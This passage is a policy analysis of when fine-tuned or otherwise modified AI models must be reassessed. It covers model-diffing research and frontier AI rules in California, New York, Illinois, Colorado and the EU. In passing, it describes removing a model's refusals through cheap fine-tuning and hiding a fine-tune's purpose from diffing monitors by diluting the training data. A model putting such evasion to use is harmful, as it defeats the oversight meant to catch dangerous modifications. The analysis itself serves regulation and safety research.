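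Testing both versions thoroughly takes time, so they also consider proxies: the money or computing spent on the modification, the amount and variety of data, or the number and size of the changes to the weights. They ran no experiments to find out whether any of these works. Instead, they propose a procedure for a regulator or researcher to follow.

1. Choose one kind of modification and the quantities that describe it.
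2. Vary those quantities systematically on several models.
3. Measure how far each modified model's capability profile moves from the original's.
4. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, set a threshold for them.

Their example is quantization. Researchers would store three older models, including GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, then check whether the number of bits predicts the change in ability.

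The earlier examples of Toolformer and Composer 2 suggest that compute alone would be a poor proxy for how much a model's behaviour has changed. The same amount of compute can also mean different things for different methods, since LoRA needs less than full fine-tuning. The direction of the change matters too, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to put an upper bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour. They set no thresholds, which they consider a matter for policy and law, and their study does not represent the Commission's position.

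### Model diffing as a cheap screen

Model diffing compares the internal workings of the original and tuned models instead of their answers. As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. These depend on both the text and the model's weights, so if testers give both models the same text, any difference in activations must come from the modification.

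Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes with their original versions. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice. The team ran the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts through both versions of each model and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words. They also added the averages to the tuned model's activations as it wrote, and the model produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. With the averages added, the cake model responded to a request for a joke by writing about baking methods.

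A language model then used these results to work out what each model had been trained for, and could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models, while the best setup without the activation results identified 39%, even with 50 prompts. Unlike a list of test questions, this method required neither the training data nor any idea of what to look for.

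The method also needs little computing. Running both versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on five tokens from each of 10,000 texts would take about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 0.3% of the computing for the 10-million-token fine-tuning run in the first section. Interpreting the results would add to this.

The traces were much weaker when the training was less narrow. Ordinary chat training left few or none, and training for a realistic specialist field left traces that were only partly detectable. When the team mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the language model could no longer reliably identify the training's purpose. A modifier could add ordinary text to hide that purpose, and a careful company might add it anyway to preserve the modified model's general abilities.

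Other methods may find subtler changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two versions give to possible next tokens. These can shift even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning, when the answers look unchanged. Several other methods look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable ideas. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), earlier tools of this type were not sensitive enough to detect the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Such tools can also give false alarms, because an apparent difference between models may partly come from how researchers trained the tool (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

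It is hard to say which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sets the results of Minder and colleagues beside those of Watch the Weights, a method that flags unusual inputs to find backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). But the two teams tested different kinds of models and scored them differently, so their figures can't be compared.

Detecting a change is also easier than showing that it is harmful. Kaplan used a published tool to measure activations associated with power-seeking in his medical models. The measure closely tracked the share of harmful training data, even when reasoning kept the change from showing in the models' answers. But training on correct advice alone also shifted the measure, without making the model more self-interested, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from adding harmful advice.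 He concludes that testers need a similar model trained on harmless data for comparison. The shift from correct advice may still have reflected some harmful change, since the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests when its reasoning was off.

Model diffing could therefore help developers decide which modified models to test first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fine-tunes have a serious new problem, and model diffing flags 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Developers would then fully test 235 models, including 45 of the 50 with the problem. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for ordinary business fine-tunes of very large models. Until someone does, developers have good reason to run more tests on flagged models but little basis for skipping tests on the others. Most of these methods also need access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator who can only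 send prompts to a closed model would have to rely on its answers.

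## What do US state bills and laws require after a modification?

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to repeat their safety assessments after every modification. California and Illinois require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, and California lets large developers decide which modifications are substantial. SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to test for the effects of later fine-tuning, but it did not clearly require a new assessment of each fine-tuned version.

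### How the drafts of SB 1047 treated fine-tuning

An early draft of the bill, from March 2024, turned the inability argument into a legal test. The Senate Judiciary Committee describes the test in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training a covered model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

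The draft also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. Trained refusals would therefore have done little to help a developer make the determination, because the experts could have removed them.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train and release the model, but it had to take precautions. These included setting reasonable requirements for anyone who built a derivative and being able to shut down the model and all its derivatives on every computer. Such a shutdown is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

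In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), proposed amendments that removed the determination, the term "hazardous capability" and, with that term, the clause about expert fine-tuning. Every developer of a covered model would instead have to assess the model's risks, including those from derivatives. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls.

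The amendments also closed a loophole. The earlier draft exempted derivatives from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have trained a model, copied it to another machine and claimed that the copy was exempt.

The committee then changed the threshold at which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative and became a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer. The earlier draft set the threshold at 25% of the computing used to train the original model, and the June version replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two thresholds are similar for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, responsibility would have passed from the original developer to the fine-tuner at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of fine-tuning under the old rule, but at only 3% of the original training compute under the new one.

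The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate a day later, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). By then, the fine-tuning rules also had a cost threshold and applied only to runs with more than $10 million in computing costs. The legislature had also softened the general duty. The June version required a developer's safety plan to give "reasonable assurance" that its models and their derivatives would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the August version required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid posing such a risk. The August standard is easier to meet when other people modify the model, because it depends on how carefully the developer acted.

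### Who should answer for someone else's fine-tune?

Business groups objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for things they couldn't control. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm, because a developer can't foresee or block every misuse of its model. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including those caused by third parties who later used the model.

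The Assembly committee supported the bill but had a similar doubt. Under the 3 × 10^25 rule, the original developer would have to guarantee that its model stayed safe even after fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original computing power. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, fine-tuning on one 65-millionth of the original number of tokens is enough to change the model's behaviour. The leaked figure may be wrong, and a change in behaviour is usually harmless, but the comparison shows how much modification the original developer would have had to anticipate.

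In the bill's defense, the Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and largely matched what developers already claimed to do. The Senate committee pointed out that seven leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release. This defense is weaker for fine-tuning, because those promises were about the companies' own systems.

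The amendments addressed some of the objections. Starting in 2027, a state agency could revise the computing thresholds as evidence improved. The final text also covered only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. A developer could therefore have argued that a criminal could have caused the same harm without its model.

If only the ill-intentioned user were liable, as the Chamber of Commerce proposed, nobody would have a duty to find out before release whether a cheap fine-tune could make the model dangerous. The original developer is usually best able to find this out, as the gpt-oss tests showed. Making the developer responsible is much harder to justify when a modifier spends $20 million fine-tuning the model on private data that the developer has never seen, yet the final text explicitly treated this kind of fine-tune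 as a derivative.

### Which fine-tunes the final text covered

Under the bill's final text, a fine-tuning run that cost more than $10 million created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a derivative if it used no more than that. Neither definition mentioned runs that cost $10 million or less.

The bill pairs 10^26 FLOP with $100 million, which gives a rough price of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The table applies the definitions to hypothetical cases, each starting from a covered model.

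| Modification | FLOP | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm trains a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | $60 | Neither definition mentions it |
| A company trains it on a huge medical collection | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | Derivative |
| A company puts it through a very long course of reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | New covered model |
| The same company does a shorter course after prices have fallen by three quarters | 3.5 × 10^25 | $8.75 million | Neither definition mentions it |
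| Someone connects it to a search tool without any training | 0 | – | Derivative |

At the first price, bringing a trillion-parameter model within either definition would have taken about 1.7 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. Nearly every fine-tune in the earlier sections would have fallen far short. Falling prices would have widened the gap. Once 10^26 FLOP cost less than about $33 million, no run below 3 × 10^25 FLOP could have cost $10 million. Fine-tuning could then no longer have produced a derivative unless the agency changed the threshold.

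The last row is odd compared with the first. A copy retrained for $5 million was not a derivative, but a copy with a new search tool was, because the definition included copies combined with other software and copies with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning. The software clause might also have covered cheap fine-tunes, since most companies build a tuned model into a larger product. But a court might well have rejected that reading, because it would have given the $10 million test almost no effect.

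thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, gives a simpler rule, under which a fine-tune remains a derivative until it reaches 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That was correct for the June version. By August, the cost test had taken the cheap runs out of the definition.

### Whether SB 1047 required a new assessment each time

The bill plainly required a new assessment after a modification in only one case, when fine-tuning created a new covered model. The company that did the fine-tuning would have become the new model's developer, with all of a developer's duties. It would have needed a written safety and security protocol before starting the fine-tuning run and an assessment before using or releasing the model.

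The rule for derivatives was less clear. A developer had to do an assessment before using a covered model or a derivative for anything beyond training, testing or legal compliance, and before making either available to the public. But even when a derivative triggered this duty, the developer had to assess whether the original covered model could cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Suppose a developer assessed and released a model in January, then released a derivative in March after $20 million of fine-tuning. On a narrow reading, the January assessment was enough because the developer had already assessed the covered model. On a broader reading, the developer had to assess the covered model again before the March release. The narrow reading fits the bill's wording better, but relying on it would have been risky because the bill also banned the developer from releasing a derivative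 that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that hadn't tested the March version would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care.

The developer would have done most of the work on modifications earlier, in the protocol. It had to set out a procedure for testing the risks of both the covered model and its derivatives, and explain in detail how that procedure dealt with modifications after training. The developer also had to consider whether someone could use the model to modify itself or another model, or to create a new covered model, in a way that might cause critical harm.

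AGORA's copy of the bill defines "post-training modification" broadly, to include fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards and combining the model with other software, with no minimum cost. The developer's tests would therefore have had to account for a $5 fine-tune that removed a model's refusals, even though that fine-tune would probably not have produced a derivative. In effect, the bill relied on a single assessment with a safety margin.

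The developer would then have had to re-evaluate its procedures, protections and safeguards, and the model's capabilities, every year. From 2026 it would also have needed an annual audit by an outside firm. A yearly review could have caught a safety margin shrinking slowly as methods improved, but it would have been less useful for a model that changed every month, because the developer could have released eleven versions between reviews.

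### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 (*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, 2026). In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also feared that its threshold would become obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They expected it to catch routine work while missing smaller models that had become dangerous through more efficient training. The agency could have revised the thresholds, but this would have helped only partly, because it could change the amount of computing but not replace computing with another measure.

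The Carnegie Endowment says that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. California's successor to that bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

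The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and has no cost test. It counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" towards the threshold, which settles a question that SB 1047 had left open. If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the model counts as a frontier model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages.

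A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes publishing the weights, but not giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The developer must publish the report by the time of release, but it doesn't need state approval and there is no waiting period.

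Section 22757.12(a)(6) of SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The law itself doesn't define "substantially modified". A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The description goes in the developer's frontier AI framework, a public document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk. The developer must review this framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

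A company could therefore define "substantial" by the computing power used, test scores, new features or its own judgement. The law also doesn't say which earlier version to compare the new one with. A company that compared each update only with the previous one might therefore never have to report a large change made in small steps.

### A duty to publish is not a duty to test

The required contents of the transparency report depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A smaller frontier developer could therefore train away its model's refusals, release the result and meet this duty without describing the model's risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of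 late amendments to SB 53, confirms that the legislature chose a less stringent report for developers below $500 million.

Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under those frameworks. But the law has no separate rule requiring developers to test each modified model.

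A duty to test can still arise indirectly, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. If a developer promises to repeat its biology and cybersecurity tests after every substantial modification, it breaks the law by skipping them. Another developer might promise to repeat them only when a quick check shows a gain of more than five points. After a smaller gain, it can comply by summarising the old results and explaining why they still apply. In both cases, a substantially modified model needs a report.

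Modified models that stay inside the company don't need a transparency report. For these models, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The duty covers assessments the developer has made, so it doesn't guarantee a new one for each version.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to check compliance. The campaign group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a particular problem for modifications, because a developer that classes an update as minor publishes nothing that an outsider could check. An employee might know that the update had raised a dangerous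 score, and the law protects employees who report a substantial danger. Other people would have to detect the change from the model's behaviour.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document or misrepresents its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class, though the damage to its reputation could easily cost more.

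Two recent reports defend the general approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving public bodies the means to check them. It notes that California still has to decide how to implement the law, including how much detail frameworks should include.

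The same reasoning partly supports leaving "substantially modified" undefined. Nobody has yet found a measure of computing or test scores that reliably separates harmless fine-tunes from harmful ones, so a fixed definition adopted in 2025 would probably have been wrong. But the approach produces useful evidence only if the published criteria are precise enough for an outsider to apply. If a company's framework committed it to a new report whenever it judged a change "significant", the public would have little to check.

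### Whether SB 53 catches a downstream modifier

SB 53 has no separate category for downstream modifiers. Whether a modifier has duties depends on whether it meets the definition of a frontier developer, which is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's specifications. The figures below are invented.

| Modifier | FLOP in the model it started with | FLOP it added | Frontier developer? |
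|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^19 | Almost certainly not |
| A start-up | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| A large software company | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The computing used to train the law firm's model is well above the threshold, but the firm did hardly any of it. If the original training counted as the firm's, anyone who spent a few dollars tuning a frontier model would become a frontier developer. This would conflict with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

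It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer. Its finished model used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so it is a frontier model. The start-up itself used only 8 × 10^25 of this, which suggests that it isn't a frontier developer. But the counting rule adds the original training run to whatever compute "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and doesn't require the same developer to have done both. A regulator could argue that the start-up should count the total.

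If the start-up doesn't count, nobody has to publish a report on the resulting frontier model, because the original developer trained a model too small to be covered and the modifier added too little to be covered. Cursor's Composer 2 was made this way, with the modifier adding about three quarters of the computing, although the total may be below the threshold. A later review could deal with such cases. According to National Law Review, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes. The legislature also noted that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

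For a company that is already a frontier developer, the reporting duty covers a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the law doesn't require the developer to have trained that model itself. A leading developer that fine-tuned a rival's open-weight frontier model and released the result would probably have to publish a report.

Under SB 53, the original developer has no duty to report again each time someone else modifies its weights. Its framework has to address catastrophic risks from deploying the model, and deployment includes making a model available for modification, so a careful developer of open-weight models would test the effects of fine-tuning before release. But SB 53 lacks SB 1047's explicit requirement to explain how the tests deal with later modifications. This may be the legislature's most important omission for open-weight models, because one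 assessment has to last for years.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the substantially amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this version closely follows SB 53 in many respects, with a few important differences. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

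Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* lists transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports among the duties in Illinois, California and New York. All three states use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company that already prepares these documents for California will probably have little extra to do in New York when it modifies a model.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties start a year later. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The required contents are much the same as in California, and large developers in both states must also summarise their risk assessments.

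From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to evaluate whether they have substantially complied with the Act. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted version of the report. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

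The audit partly addresses the complaint that nobody checks compliance. An auditor could ask for a list of the year's updates and check whether the developer had applied its own criteria consistently. But a developer with lax criteria might pass after retesting very little, because the Act mainly requires it to follow the framework it wrote. An annual audit would also come too late to stop the release of a particular update.

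These laws cover few models today, but Mondaq reports projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Other states may copy this design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.

### Colorado's rule for high-risk systems

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, covered systems of any size that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required most companies that use such a system to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available.

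The law defined that term as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A fine-tune could therefore have required a new assessment only if it created such a risk, regardless of its cost. The definition excluded changes that resulted from a system continuing to learn in use, if the company had planned for them in its first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

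The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and its contents remained in dispute, so the 2024 wording is a better guide to how such a rule can work than to what companies must do now. The law was also narrower in purpose than the frontier laws, since it addressed unfair decisions about individuals and did not cover weapons or cyberattacks.

For those decisions, the 2024 wording required a new assessment and defined the change that triggers it, which SB 53 does not do for catastrophic risk. A definition based on risk is hard to apply, because a company may not know whether a fine-tune has created a new risk until it has tested the result. If it decides without testing that there is no new risk, it skips the assessment that might have found one. The 90-day period also let the company use the modified system before finishing the assessment. That might be acceptable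 for a lending tool whose errors the company can find and correct, but assessing open weights would be of little use once thousands of people had downloaded them.

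## When do EU and Chinese rules ask for a new assessment of a modified model?

EU rules require the developer of a very large model to keep its risk assessment current through every later change. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on that duty only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which fine-tuning almost never does. For AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, the EU will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", starting in December 2027. China tells providers of public AI services to repeat their own assessment after important updates, and largely lets them decide which updates are important.

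### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document their models, though the Act exempts certain open-source ones. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

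Fine-tuning can produce a new model under the EU AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes that model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification indicates such a change.

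If the original model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens, its training used 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold for a modifier is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table applies this threshold to some invented cases.

| Modification | FLOP | Share of original compute | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the refusals with 1 million tokens | 6 × 10^17 | 0.000006% | No |
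| A law firm trains on 10 million tokens | 6 × 10^18 | 0.00006% | No |
| A health company trains on 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.8% | No |
| A software company does a very long course of reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes |

The law firm would have to train on over 500,000 times as much text to reach the threshold. Because the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, ordinary fine-tuning crosses the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training, or 5.6 trillion here. LoRA needs less compute per token, so a modifier using it could train on about half as many tokens as the original developer before crossing the threshold. Cursor's Composer 2, with about three times the compute of its base model, is a rare known case far above the threshold.

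A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used takes as its threshold a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. These fallbacks can be much stricter than the main rule. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 if the modifier knows or can estimate the figure and 3.3 × 10^24 if it can't. For one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the thresholds are 3 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 90 apart. A modifier whose compute falls between the two thresholds therefore has a strong reason to find or estimate the original figure.

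The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a case near the threshold can be hard to decide. Suppose a modifier estimates its own run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the original at 10^25, a share of 30%. If each estimate is off by up to 30%, the real share could be anywhere from 16% to 56%.

### What the new provider has to do

For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider adds information about the change to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it used. The health company in the table would not have to explain how someone else trained the original model, even if it had passed the threshold for becoming a provider.

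The limit doesn't apply to the duties for models with systemic risk, which matter most for safety. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must meet all of these duties, including notifying the Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reads the text the same way. The software company in the table would have to assess the whole modified model, since it could hardly judge the risk of 4 × 10^24 FLOP of added training separately from the original model.

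A company that uses its modified model only internally may have no provider duties. This exemption applies only if the internal use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. It never applies to models with systemic risk.

### What changed from the draft

In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a draft for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. The draft set fixed compute thresholds, while the final text made them relative to the original model.

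| Case | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier takes on basic duties | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original compute |
| Modifier of a systemic-risk model takes on systemic-risk duties | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above a third of the original compute |
| Original is below 10^25 FLOP but the modification takes the total above it | Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties | No separate rule |
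| Original provider makes a very large change | May create a distinct model | Always the same model |

The health company's run would have triggered basic duties under the draft. The final text raised the threshold for those duties about a thousandfold for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for systemic-risk duties stayed nearly the same for a model of that size but rose tenfold for one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The draft also said that a modifier with systemic-risk duties should conduct the risk assessment "anew", using whatever information was available about the original model.

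Dropping the rule in the third row seems to leave a gap when the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. For example, if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.4 × 10^24, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for presuming systemic risk. But the original developer was below that threshold, and the modifier isn't a provider by the compute test because it added only 30% of the original compute. Apparently nobody then has to assess systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate the model as having it. If the original used less than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total can pass 10^25 only if the modification exceeds a third of the original compute, which makes the modifier a provider of a model above the ordinary threshold.

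### The Commission's reasons, and where they are weak

The European Commission starts from general EU product law, under which a product counts as new only after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model significantly and to use enough data to matter for copyright. The Commission also chose a relative threshold to treat models of different sizes equally, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. In its answers to common questions, it adds that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

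Another argument for using compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts. A rule based on changed behaviour would make every modifier test its model to find out whether it needed a new assessment. There are several hundred thousand public derivatives, mostly of small models, so this would mean a lot of testing for little safety benefit.

But the argument from equal treatment only justifies adjusting the threshold for the number of parameters, and the threshold also adjusts for how much text the original developer used. If two models are the same size and one was trained on three times as many tokens, a modifier can do three times as much fine-tuning on that one before becoming a provider. It isn't obvious why a longer original training run should make the same fine-tune less significant.

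The rule also treats each modification separately. If one company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, its share is 30%. If a second company then adds the same amount to the modified model, its share is 23%, because that model was trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they have added 60% of the original compute, but neither has exceeded the threshold. The guidelines don't say whether anyone should add the two modifications together.

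The most serious objection to the one-third rule is that the compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safeguards, as the row on removing refusals shows. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but the measures of behaviour in the Joint Research Centre's study haven't yet produced a usable threshold. A fine-tune that uses little compute could still meet the underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk, since the one-third rule is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. But in its answers, the Commission describes the rule as if the compute test were decisive, so a modifier could reasonably rely on it.

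The AI Office accepted this because it assumed, in the draft guidelines, that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk and that few or none would reach its threshold. It also reasoned, in both the draft and final guidelines, that the original provider couldn't reasonably be expected to have allowed for the effects of a modification above the threshold. This implies that the original provider should allow for smaller modifications. In effect, the EU relies on the original provider's assessment to cover nearly every fine-tune, which is safe only if that assessment includes versions of the model with refusals removed.

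The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Changes by the original provider

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the company later does to the model, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, stresses that such work never produces a new model, however much compute it uses.

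Even if an update is too small to make a new model, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk continuously throughout the model's life cycle. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider therefore doesn't automatically have to do a complete assessment for each update.

Fine-tuning can bring a model under the systemic-risk rules for the first time. A provider that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10^24 crosses the threshold of 10^25. Providers therefore have to keep track of compute after release and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, has no systemic risk, but it can't base this on safeguards such as trained refusals. If the Commission accepts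 the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

It isn't always clear who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests the developer, which keeps the weights, would often remain responsible for the tuned version.

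### Updates and similar models in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains more detailed rules on reassessment. Companies can choose to sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. They must also give the AI Office a model report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

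The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, access to new tools, a large increase in the computing used to produce answers, and serious incidents. The company must base the update on another full assessment, though it can keep the parts of the old one that are still appropriate. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company has to finish the assessment and the update before it releases the changed version.

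Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month.

Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, which may be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. It decides in advance when to run them, for example after a set time, after a certain amount of training or before it gives more people access. A developer that retrains its model every month could run short tests on each version and do a full assessment when the results show a material change. This approach is sensible, but it depends on whether the short tests can detect such a change.

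An earlier assessment can also reduce the work of assessing a similar model. For each risk separately, the Code lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process. Broadly, three conditions apply.

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
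3. The company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies is exempt from evaluation by independent outside experts and from the six-monthly update. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company doesn't have to publish summaries of its framework and model report for such a model. The company needs to know the reference model well, so it will normally compare two of its own models.

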